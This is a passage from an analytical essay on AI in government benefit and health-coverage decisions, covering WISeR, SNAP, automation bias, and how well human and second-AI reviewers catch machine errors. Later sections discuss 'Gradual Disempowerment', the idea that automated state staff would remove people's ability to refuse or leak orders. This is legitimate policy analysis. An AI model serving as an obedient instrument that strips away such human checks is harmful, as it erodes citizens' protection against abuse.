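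The random sample would also help show whether the model selects some groups too often. The Administrative Fairness Lab says earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. DWP keeps some of the selection criteria secret to protect the benefit system, presumably from fraudsters who could adjust their claims to avoid selection. A claimant who did nothing wrong may therefore never learn why the department chose her.

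### Refusals and payments in Medicare

A larger system is already affecting patients in the United States. Medicare, the federal health insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled, traditionally rarely required prior authorisation, meaning approval before a treatment. In January 2026 it began using companies with AI tools to review 13 kinds of treatment in six states. The government will test the programme, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), until 2031.

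Some of these treatments warranted closer review. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* cites a government warning that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which cover wounds, had risen by nearly 700% in two years. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on WISeR treatments in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

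The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, describes how a company reviews treatments for Medicare coverage. A doctor can ask for approval before the treatment, and the company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. The company uses software and clinicians to compare the request with Medicare's existing coverage criteria. Before it refuses a request, one of its clinicians or clinical reviewers must confirm that the request doesn't meet the criteria. The doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. If a doctor doesn't seek approval first, the same company reviews the treatment afterward, before Medicare pays.

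If the doctor treats the patient despite the company's refusal and sends the bill, Medicare's regional claims contractor denies it without another medical review. Only the contractor's decision is formally the denial of a claim, and it is the one the patient or doctor can appeal, but it rests on the company's medical judgement. The clinician's review before the refusal is therefore the only human review of the medical question that is required until someone resubmits or appeals.

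CMS says that AI never makes the final decision not to pay. Cohere Health, which works in Texas, goes further, saying its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, a critical newsletter that relays press reports, quotes this and adds that officials and companies in Texas estimated that 62% of requests were approved at the first attempt. Software that only approves requests still affects refusals, because clinicians know that every request they receive is one the software did not approve. How often reviewers miss a machine's mistakes in these conditions matters more here than who issues the refusal.

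The companies earn money for refusals but not for approvals. For each qualifying refusal, CMS starts with the average amount Medicare spends on that treatment in the region and deducts an amount for savings that existing checks already achieved. It pays the company 25% of the remainder, adjusted for the quality of the company's work. If the average is $1,000 and the deduction is 10%, the company receives $1,000 × 0.9 × 0.25, or $225, before the quality adjustment. Medicare pays its older contractors for such reviews based on what the reviews cost them (Senate record on congress.wiki, 2026).

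CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards against companies refusing too many requests. A company loses its payment if a resubmission or an appeal overturns the refusal. It gets only one payment for each patient and treatment, and must cover the cost of reviewing every resubmission. CMS also audits decisions and can reduce payments, demand a corrective plan or expel a company. Doctors who submit at least ten requests and win approval for 90% of them can become exempt from review, so the companies should eventually see fewer requests from doctors who follow the rules. But a company still keeps its fee for a wrong refusal that nobody contests, unless an audit catches it, so the safeguards depend a good deal on doctors and patients persisting after a refusal.

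Early figures show that WISeR reduced treatment. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study that compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Epidural steroid injections, which treat back pain, fell by 15.0% in the first six months, and the other treatments by 19.5%. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they could not yet tell whether the missing care had been wasteful or necessary. Because the study measured the whole programme, it cannot separate the effect of AI from that of requiring doctors to get approval first, which might have reduced treatment just as much with human reviewers.

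EFF obtained about 1,800 pages of records after suing CMS. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, the records show that in the first three months CMS asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or corrective plans, over problems that included late responses and technical failures. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that CMS later ordered Virtix Health, the company in Washington state, to submit a corrective plan for missing its deadlines. CMS can evidently detect and punish lateness, but wrong medical judgements are harder to find because someone has to reread the patient's records.

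Congress had no chance to object to WISeR before it took effect. In May its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, determined that CMS should have submitted the program to Congress first, Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*.

### Checking food stamps before payment

American states are adopting AI for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps, which helps about 36 million people buy groceries. News From The States' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reported in March that Michigan's health department had begun using an AI tool to check cases for errors before paying benefits. The department's chief operating officer told state senators that the tool had read 17,500 cases in three months, far more than staff could review by hand.

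He also said that about 1,500 of these readings had caught more than $150,000 in potential errors, or roughly $100 per reading. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) gives both figures. The department did not say how many of these potential errors staff had confirmed, or how many correct payments the tool had wrongly questioned. The ACLU, a civil rights organisation, has asked for records on this and wants to know how the tool handles complicated applications and those from people whose first language isn't English.

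Nevada and West Virginia have also invested in AI tools for SNAP cases, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Florida is still planning its system. Its legislative leaders set aside $4 million for a contract, Garcia reported in *Florida may hire an AI vendor*, and Democratic lawmakers have since questioned the plan, according to WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026).

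The sudden interest comes from a 2025 federal law. The federal government used to pay for all SNAP benefits, but most states with payment error rates of 6% or more will eventually have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost. The national error rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year. A state that distributes $1 billion in benefits a year could therefore owe $50 million to $150 million a year, so a $4 million software contract looks cheap even if nobody knows how well the software works.

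Most of these errors aren't fraud. CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* explains that they include underpayments as well as overpayments, and that they mostly come from complex rules, changing incomes and missing paperwork. Software that catches an overpayment before it is made could spare a family from having to repay it. Because underpayments also count as errors, states have a reason to find people who are getting too little.

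States have much less incentive to avoid wrongly refusing people. The federal government measures wrongful refusals separately, and the new charge to states depends only on the payment error rate. A state could lower that rate by demanding more documents from households with irregular incomes, because those that give up receive no payments that could be wrong. This could happen without anyone programming the tool to refuse people, if staff asked for more proof whenever it flagged a case.

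### Budgets, backlogs and the benefits so far

The law that penalises states for SNAP errors also cuts the federal contribution to the cost of running the programme, according to Ballotpedia's *Implementation of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program provisions*. States therefore have to make fewer mistakes with less federal money for staff. Vollers, in *Red states target SNAP fraud, errors under threat of costly federal penalties*, cites a researcher who blames staff shortages and outdated technology for many of the existing errors. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that states are using AI to reduce caseloads and that advocates see little evidence of safeguards.

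Medicare is under similar pressure. *Is WISeR Wise?*, a guide to the model by the consultancy PYA, reports that the head of CMS, Mehmet Oz, wants to cut the budgets of its regional claims contractors by 30% and have them keep doing their present work. In Britain, the number of benefit claimants rose by 2.4 million between 2019 and 2023. The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) overpaid £9.5 billion in 2024–25 and that auditors have qualified its accounts for 37 years in a row because of error and fraud. Ministers under this kind of pressure may buy a tool marketed as able to read every file, even if they don't believe in government by machine.

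Automation doesn't always replace staff. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) plans to put 2,000 more anti-fraud specialists in its local offices while it expands data matching, and a system that flags more cases creates more work for staff. Officials are more likely to lose control where managers cut staff before the software has delivered the expected savings, because the office then has nobody to check the flags or take the work back.

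Some of the promised benefits are real. DWP built a model that predicts which child maintenance arrangements are likely to break down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* reports DWP's own estimates that the model keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears and saves the time of 49 full-time staff. The design is sensible because a false alarm leads a caseworker to contact a family unnecessarily, whereas a false alarm in a benefit check can delay someone's rent.

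Assessments of software should also consider the mistakes made by the officials it would replace. In Britain, errors by officials led to about £1 billion in benefit overpayments and £1.2 billion in underpayments in 2024–25. Flawed guidance at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) led it to wrongly record 26,000 carers as overpaid. Software that applies fixed rules would treat identical claims alike, but it would also repeat any mistake in those rules in every claim the mistake affects.

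Data matching could also help people who get too little. The Public Accounts Committee reports that British claimants missed out on about £3.7 billion in 2024–25 because they hadn't told DWP about changes in their circumstances, such as a disability getting worse. Finding these people would make the system more accurate but cost the government money, so a department told to save money has less reason to build software to find them.

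## Why human reviewers miss machine errors

Agencies that automate part of a decision usually promise that a person will check the result, as those running Universal Credit and WISeR do. The check protects people only if the reviewer notices when the machine is wrong. Researchers have studied whether reviewers do so for more than forty years, at first mostly with pilots and plant operators, and most of their results are discouraging. But staff in some offices have caught many errors, and their working conditions help to explain why reviewers elsewhere miss them.

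### What governments ask of reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills and guidance. Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it, though they suggest that reviewers should be able to override the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant facts.

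Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign them, and in most high-stakes settings an official already does. Discretion helps only if officials override the tool in the right cases. In London, police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct at three times the actual rate. American judges, by contrast, often departed from risk scores, but mainly to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended for release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

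The evidence on judges is hard to interpret because a judge may know something about a defendant that the score leaves out, so a higher detention rate doesn't show which overrides were mistakes. The racial gap among defendants with the same score is harder to justify, and it suggests that discretion can add bias as well as remove it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reaches a similar view in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The paper lists a dozen false assumptions about human oversight, including that software will hand unusual cases to a person and that a decision stops being automated once somebody supervises it. It illustrates them mostly with well-known failures, so it is a better guide to how oversight fails than to how often. Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in public before they adopt it, while the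 EDPS concentrates on improving human review.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It can lead an official to refuse a claim because the software recommended refusal, even though payslips in the file contradict the software's figure. It can also lead the official to overlook a problem because the software raised no alert.

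Experience does not reliably prevent reviewers from missing machine errors. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case notes. They chose worse when they received a wrong recommendation with a brief, easily understood explanation.

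In an experiment described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), people who monitored automated recommendations were less likely to adjust those with larger errors than those with smaller ones. When they did adjust a badly wrong recommendation, they tended to change it by less. Having a human monitor also made people more willing to use automated advice, which is a problem if the monitor misses the worst errors.

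Many people accept a machine's advice when it suits them rather than deferring to machines in general, so a reviewer who shares the software's prejudice has no reason to correct it. An experiment on evaluating teachers found no automation bias overall, but participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. EDPS reports a larger study by the European Commission's research centre, with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow an AI system designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

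### Ten reviewers and a million cases

Suppose an office has ten reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year. If they handle 100,000 cases a year, they have 9.6 minutes for each, roughly what the official in the housing benefit example needed to check the tenant's income against her wage slips. If automation lets the office process a million cases a year with the same staff, they have 58 seconds for each. The office would need 100 reviewers to spend 9.6 minutes on each case again.

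Suppose that 5% of the 100,000 outputs are wrong and that reviewers catch 30% of the errors. They correct 1,500 and miss 3,500, and everyone affected by the missed errors has still had the human review that the agency promised.

Managers can make matters worse by rewarding speed. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices when the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices. They could have checked the figures and, at least in theory, had the power to stop a notice. But according to EDPS, many processed the notices without a proper review because internal targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

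Some officials say they lack the staff for human review. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" and said "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas wants AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026).

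Rojas was speaking about IT work. His department also oversees food stamps, but he did not propose letting agents decide who gets them. He wanted agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and would let them run without a person only on well-analysed networks with continuous monitoring and good risk management. This is reasonable for routine IT tasks, because an agent that can do very little needs less supervision. It would be much harder to apply to benefits, where even an agent with narrow permissions could cut off the money someone needs for rent. A US customs official at the same event still favoured keeping humans in the loop.

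### What the child-welfare screeners could see

Reviewers with enough time also need something to check the output against. The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20. A technical fault then made some scores wrong, partly because database searches returned zeros in place of the correct values.

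*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used data on 11,802 reports to compare workers' decisions with the scores a faulty tool should have given. The tool labelled the riskiest cases as mandatory to investigate, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They still investigated only 66% of the cases with this label, and 57% of those where the fault had produced the label by mistake.

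The hotline workers did much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The social workers who visited these families accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the others. The hotline workers had evidently recognised signs of risk that the displayed score did not reflect.

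The result is limited because most displayed scores were correct or close to it. A "correct" score is also only what the tool would have calculated without the fault, and it may still be wrong about a child. Workers were not as clearly able to spot scores that were too high, except among the highest scores. People who screen abuse reports may be especially alert to children they might miss. The Allegheny results are therefore less reassuring for benefit checks, where a score that is too high can get an innocent claimant investigated.

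De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the original information mattered a great deal. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they could see the correct history even where the tool had counted zero. The tool displayed only a score, without the data or reasoning behind it. A summary of the data might have helped workers find the fault, but they might also have trusted the summary and stopped looking at the records.

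Explanations may not be able to replace evidence. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. EDPS cites other research showing that explanations can reduce overreliance, particularly when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to get the answer right. Both findings make sense if people use an explanation to save effort. In the cleaner's case, the sentence "income is above the limit because of last month's wages" sounds convincing and would save the official from opening the payslips. Showing the two pay dates next to the calculation would let him see the mistake.

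### Checking work that nobody does any more

The Allegheny workers had also learned to decide cases before the tool existed, an advantage that may not last. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired afterwards would do as well.

Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which both Green and EDPS cite, explains why this loss of skill matters. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the same operator to make sure it works properly. The operator also gets less practice, because the system now does the routine work. When the system fails, the operator has to take over a difficult case with rarely used skills. EDPS cites the 2009 Air France crash as an example. The pilots relied on automated systems they did not understand well enough, and they lacked the means to fly the plane by hand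 when those systems failed.

A benefits office could lose its skills in the same way, but more slowly. As the officials who used to calculate irregular incomes retire, their replacements learn to approve the system's calculations instead. Eventually, nobody in the office may remember why being paid every four weeks makes a claimant's income harder to calculate.

Language models could speed up this loss because they supply finished answers. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own experiments, in which participants relied on AI more over time when it gave direct answers than when it helped them think a problem through. When it later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. Spatola gives no figures in the article, so the size of the effect is unclear. If it is large,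 a trial in the first month after an office installs a system would overestimate how well its reviewers will catch errors a year later.

### Why officials are afraid to disagree

In 2014 Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups based on 24 pieces of information. The group determined what help they could apply for, and those in the third group, about 30% of the total, were offered little in practice. Job centre clerks could change the result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics suggest they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

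A low override rate can mean that reviewers agree with a good system. Spanish police use VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and the EDPS reports that an external audit found officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time. If the system was wrong in 5% of cases, the officers could have overridden exactly those cases and corrected every error, or overridden a different 5%, correcting none and adding new ones.

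Agreement with the profiling system probably doesn't explain why clerks in Polish job centres accepted its results. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail, but also feared trouble with their supervisors if anyone later questioned a decision. EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The government decided to scrap the system after a Constitutional Court ruling and criticism from auditors and campaigners.

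A clerk can be acting rationally when she defers to the machine. If she accepts a wrong result, she has followed the usual procedure, but if she wrongly changes a result, the mistake is visibly hers. A correct override benefits the claimant, who may never find out about it.

The public may be more forgiving than supervisors. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran two preregistered survey experiments on three representative American samples to test whether people blame judges for departing from an algorithm. They found no support for the pattern of blame they had expected, whether the judge agreed or disagreed with the algorithm. But unlike supervisors, survey respondents have no power over an official's career. The fears in Poland concerned supervisors, so telling staff that the public won't mind would do little to reassure them.

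Officials who follow the machine can still be blamed for its errors. Green describes how Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues more broadly that human oversight lets senior officials and suppliers blame frontline staff for problems they did not create. The Detroit investigators deserved some of the blame, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

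### When a human adds accuracy

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, a difference researchers conventionally call small.

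That average covers very different results, depending on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. On bird pictures, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

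Reviewers can also introduce errors by changing correct outputs, and the more accurate the software is, the fewer of these mistakes they can make before review does more harm than good. In the office with 100,000 cases, reviewers corrected 1,500 of the 5,000 errors. If they also wrongly changed 2% of the 95,000 correct outputs, they would create 1,900 new errors, and the office would end up with 5,400 errors instead of the 5,000 it would have had without review. Review reduces the total only if reviewers spoil fewer than about 1.6% of the correct outputs. If the software were wrong in 30% of cases and reviewers corrected the same share of errors, they could spoil almost 13% before increasing the total.

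These results qualify Green's conclusion. He is right that people often override the wrong cases, but they can help a good deal when they have information the software lacks. For example, an official can phone the cleaner to find out how often she gets paid, but is unlikely to improve on the software's addition. Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally, while an office might accept a few more small errors to catch one that would make a family lose its home.

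The experiments are an imperfect guide to today's government offices. Most involved choosing from a fixed set of options, often with participants recruited online, and all predate the current generation of language models. If AI systems have since overtaken people at more tasks, a human reviewer would lower accuracy in more cases than these averages suggest. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. They recommend giving people and AI separate parts of a task, though only three of the experiments tested a fixed division.

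### Giving reviewers fewer cases

Reviewers could spend longer on each case if they reviewed fewer cases. In the table, the ten reviewers face a million outputs, 50,000 of which are wrong. The catch rates are invented, at 10% of errors for a 58-second review and 30% for a 9.6-minute review.

| Cases reviewed | Time for each | Errors in those cases | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
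| All 1,000,000 | 58 seconds | 50,000 | 5,000 | 45,000 |
| 100,000 chosen at random | 9.6 minutes | 5,000 | 1,500 | 48,500 |
| 100,000 that contain half of all errors | 9.6 minutes | 25,000 | 7,500 | 42,500 |

Reviewing fewer cases only helps if the office can tell which ones are likely to be wrong. Here the selected tenth would have to contain more than a third of all errors to beat a quick look at every case. An office could select the cases in which the software is least confident, but EDPS warns that software often fails to identify the cases it handles badly, and that people whose cases nobody selects may suffer unnoticed errors.

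Reviewing a random sample corrects few errors directly, but it also covers cases that the software treats as safe, as with the Universal Credit reviews. If the same mistake turns up in twenty sampled files, the office can correct the software and reopen every similar case. The people affected may have gone without money until then, which is why the EDPS does not regard sampling as a full substitute for checking a decision before it takes effect.

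### Planting errors and deciding first

Reviewers who rarely see a mistake stop looking for one. X-ray screeners face the same problem, and EDPS describes a system that inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. A benefits office could do the same with invented claims that contain errors. For an office with ten reviewers, planting 1,000 of these among 100,000 files would add about 160 hours of work, or 1% of the reviewers' time. If the reviewers caught 30% of the planted errors, the office would know their catch rate to within about 3 percentage points.

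Planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody has already thought of. Nobody would have planted a file with pay every four weeks before noticing that the menu had no option for it. Staff may also learn to recognise the fakes. But planting errors is the cheapest way to find out whether reviewers correct errors at all, and a manager who sees that they catch 30% can no longer claim that human review makes the system safe.

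EDPS cites research in which people who had experienced a system's failures during training were less prone to automation bias. According to Green, however, training reduces the bias without eliminating it, and people still defer to the system even when explicitly told to verify its output.

Another remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. Green cites experiments in which this improved the combined result, and EDPS says that some radiologists are already encouraged to work this way. Deciding first prevents the machine's answer from shaping a reviewer's initial reading of the file. It also keeps her in practice and produces a record of how often her answers differ from the machine's.

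Officials who decide a case before consulting the software have to do all the work it was supposed to save. An office that bought the software to cut costs will not require this for every claim, but it could for a random tenth, or for decisions that would stop someone's income. The officials would also need the original documents, because anyone working from a summary the software wrote is not deciding independently of it.

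An office can instead have two people judge a case without knowing each other's answer. If each independently catches 30% of errors, together they will catch 51%. But with the same ten reviewers, each would have only 4.8 minutes per file and would probably catch fewer errors. Two tired officials looking at the same misleading screen may also miss the same errors.

### A second AI as checker

A second AI system could check every output without tiring, and at much lower cost than a person, but its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. If it catches 80% of the 5,000 errors in the office's 100,000 outputs, 1,000 remain. But if both systems make the same mistake in half of the 5,000 cases, the second misses those 2,500 errors and catches 80% of the rest, which leaves 3,000.

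Two systems are likely to make the same mistake when they use the same faulty data or follow the same instructions. If the payroll record assigns two paydays to one month and neither system has the payslips, checking with the second system does not help. Models from different developers may share fewer mistakes, though they may still have been trained on much the same web pages. The second system, like a human reviewer, should work from the original documents without access to the first system's answer.

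A checker will also flag some correct outputs. If it flags 5% of the 95,000 correct ones, it adds 4,750 false alarms to the 2,000 real errors. The ten reviewers would then have 6,750 flagged cases a year, with more than two hours for each. That is enough time to phone the claimant and ask for the missing payslip, so a second AI used this way could make human review considerably better.

But nobody looks at the other 93,250 cases, including the 3,000 with errors that the second system missed. Reviewers would have good reason to trust the two systems when they agree, because the shared result would usually be correct. To find the remaining errors, the office would have to give its reviewers a random sample of the undisputed cases as well, or rely on complaints from the people it had wrongly refused.

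## How dependence on human staff has limited states

Human reviewers can catch mistakes, and officials have also obstructed orders that their rulers wanted carried out, by refusing them, delaying them or warning the people who would be harmed. A ruler who needs thousands of officials, police and soldiers has to allow for the risk that some will do this, but might not have to if AI systems could do the same work.

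### What states need from people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve people's interests largely because they cannot run without people. They think this dependence may matter more than voting, the more visible means of control. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who linked the growth of responsive institutions to rulers' need for money and soldiers. A state that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to extend political rights.

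Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI systems produce much of a country's output, the state can fund itself by taxing their owners and has less reason to keep citizens educated and productive. Governments are also restrained because police and soldiers can refuse orders, and may stage a coup if the government mistreats them or their families. Automated forces would weaken both restraints. AI systems that draft and interpret law could also make it too complicated for citizens to use without AI.

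States would have reasons to replace human staff with AI. Rival states might automate first, software costs less than salaries, and AI officials, "if successfully controlled", would not take bribes, build their own following or object on principle. In the milder outcome, elections would continue and services might even improve, but voters would have less and less influence on policy. In the extreme outcome, the state would pursue its own survival and treat people as an obstacle.

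An illegal order is also harder to keep secret when more people have to take part. Suppose everyone who learns of the order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it. The chance that nobody leaks is less than 1% if 5,000 officials must know (0.999 to the power of 5,000), and about 95% if only 50 must know. This calculation assumes that people decide independently. A ruler who needed only 50 people would also choose them for loyalty, which might make a leak even less likely.

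### States that live on oil

Some states already depend less on taxpayers because most of their revenue comes from sources such as oil. Political scientists call these rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay little tax demand less say in politics, and that the ruler can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the same comparison in *Position*, a paper proposing a tax on AI use. They add that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Gulf monarchies have spent heavily on health care, subsidies and government jobs for their citizens. The monarchies' example suggests that a state with little need for taxes may still look after people while giving them little power.

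Researchers also disagree about whether oil causes dictatorship. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth hindered democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found in 2011 that it generally did not. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive oil wealth if they are already in place, which gives some reason for optimism about AI in established democracies.

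Even oil states have needed staff. In the autumn of 1978, striking Iranian oil workers cut production by more than half, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, which let the revolution win. The shah had oil income, but he depended on workers to pump the oil and soldiers to control the streets. A fully automated state would depend on neither, so comparing it to an oil state understates what full automation could do. The comparison fits a partly automated state better, because such a state would still need some workers who could strike.

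### Weber and Arendt on officials

Max Weber, the German sociologist who wrote the classic account of bureaucracy, expected officials to set aside their own convictions. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he said that an official may object to an order he thinks wrong, but if his superior insists, his honour lies in carrying it out as though he agreed. In *Economy and Society*, he argued that bureaucracy works best when it keeps personal feelings out of official business. He also noted that an invader can keep a country's administration running by replacing only the people at the top.

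An AI system could fit Weber's ideal of the obedient official better than any clerk. However, Weber's official objects to an order he thinks is wrong before carrying it out, and he has a salary, a reputation and legal duties that give him something to lose. An AI system objects only if its training or instructions lead it to, and punishment does not matter to it the way prison matters to a person.

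Weber also thought that expert staff gain power over the ruler they serve. They know the files and can keep them secret, while the ruler is an amateur in most of what his government does. According to Weber, when Frederick the Great issued decrees against serfdom in Prussia, his officials ignored them as the ideas of a dilettante. So staff can limit a ruler without helping the population. A ruler who depends on AI would remain an amateur, but power might pass from thousands of officials to the few people who understand and maintain the systems.

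The political philosopher Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody", and argued in *On Violence* (1970) that it is the most tyrannical form of government because nobody is left to answer for what it does. Responsibility would be even harder to locate if an AI system refused someone a benefit, since the official could blame the software, the department could blame its supplier, and the supplier could blame the department's instructions. But the bureaucracies Arendt described were still staffed by people whom a court could try, as an Israeli court had tried Eichmann. A court can punish the people who deploy an AI system but not the system itself.

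Arendt also anticipated the central claim of *Gradual Disempowerment* by 55 years. She argued that no government has ever rested on violence alone, because even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers who support him. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, by letting one man kill whomever he pleased.

### Registers and police under German occupation

After Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940, most Dutch civil servants stayed in their jobs. Municipal registers already recorded each resident's religion for ordinary administrative purposes. When the Germans ordered Jews to register in January 1941, almost all complied, and Dutch officials processed the forms. Amsterdam's officials drew a map on which each dot stood for ten Jewish residents. Jacobus Lentz, who headed the national inspectorate of population registers, designed an identity card that was unusually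 hard to forge. About three quarters of the country's roughly 140,000 Jews died in the Holocaust.

In France the share was about a quarter. The French census had not asked about religion since 1872, so the authorities had to build a register of Jews. René Carmille ran the Vichy government's statistical service and its punched-card machines while secretly working for the Resistance. In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), the journalist Edwin Black says Carmille sabotaged the processing of data on Jews, and he sees punched cards as an important reason for the difference between the two countries. The Germans arrested Carmille in 1944, and he died in Dachau.

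Historians dispute how much Carmille's work delayed the persecution and how much the machines mattered. The Paris police did not need the machines, because they had a paper card index of Jews. In July 1942 they used the index to look for about 27,000 foreign and stateless Jews and arrested about 13,000 people. Some of the others escaped arrest because police officers had leaked warnings.

Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller compared the deportations from the Netherlands and France and put more weight on who held power. The SS and German police could act more freely in the Netherlands than in France, where they relied on the Vichy government, which became less cooperative after church leaders protested in the summer of 1942. Jews in France also had more time and more places to hide. Marnix Croes found that survival rates differed widely between parts of the Netherlands, although the registers were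 much the same. A good register probably made murder easier, but it cannot explain the whole difference between the countries.

A government can still obtain records that another government collected for a harmless purpose, and digital records are far easier to copy and search than Dutch registration cards were. AI could also replace clerks like those who processed the forms. But today's language models can't make arrests, just as punched cards couldn't. As long as people make the arrests, some of them can warn the people on the list.

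People who have the chance to refuse an order do not always take it. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a German reserve police battalion of nearly 500 men that was ordered to murder the Jews of Józefów, in Poland. Before the shooting, the commander offered to excuse the older men who did not feel up to it, and only about a dozen men stepped forward at first. More dropped out during the killing, but most took part. Historians still argue about whether conformity or antisemitism better explains why.

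One official can sometimes disrupt a state's plan by revealing it. In 1943 Georg Duckwitz, a German diplomat in Copenhagen, told Danish politicians when the Germans planned to arrest the country's Jews. More than 7,000 escaped to Sweden, and the Germans deported fewer than 500. His warning worked because many Danes then hid people and took them across the water. History gives little reason to expect officials to refuse orders en masse, but more reason to think it is hard for large organisations to keep a crime secret.

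### The Stasi's people and its files

In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and some 180,000 informers, or about one in 60 of the country's 16 million people. It left behind about 111 kilometres of files. In June of that year it counted around 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members, so it knew its organised opponents well. By November hundreds of thousands of people were demonstrating, and very few of them had belonged to these groups.

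The Stasi collected more information than its staff could read and connect. Language models could now do much of that reading cheaply, but they could not make leaders act on it. Erich Honecker, who led East Germany until October 1989, later said he had paid little attention to the Stasi's reports because he could read much the same in the Western press.

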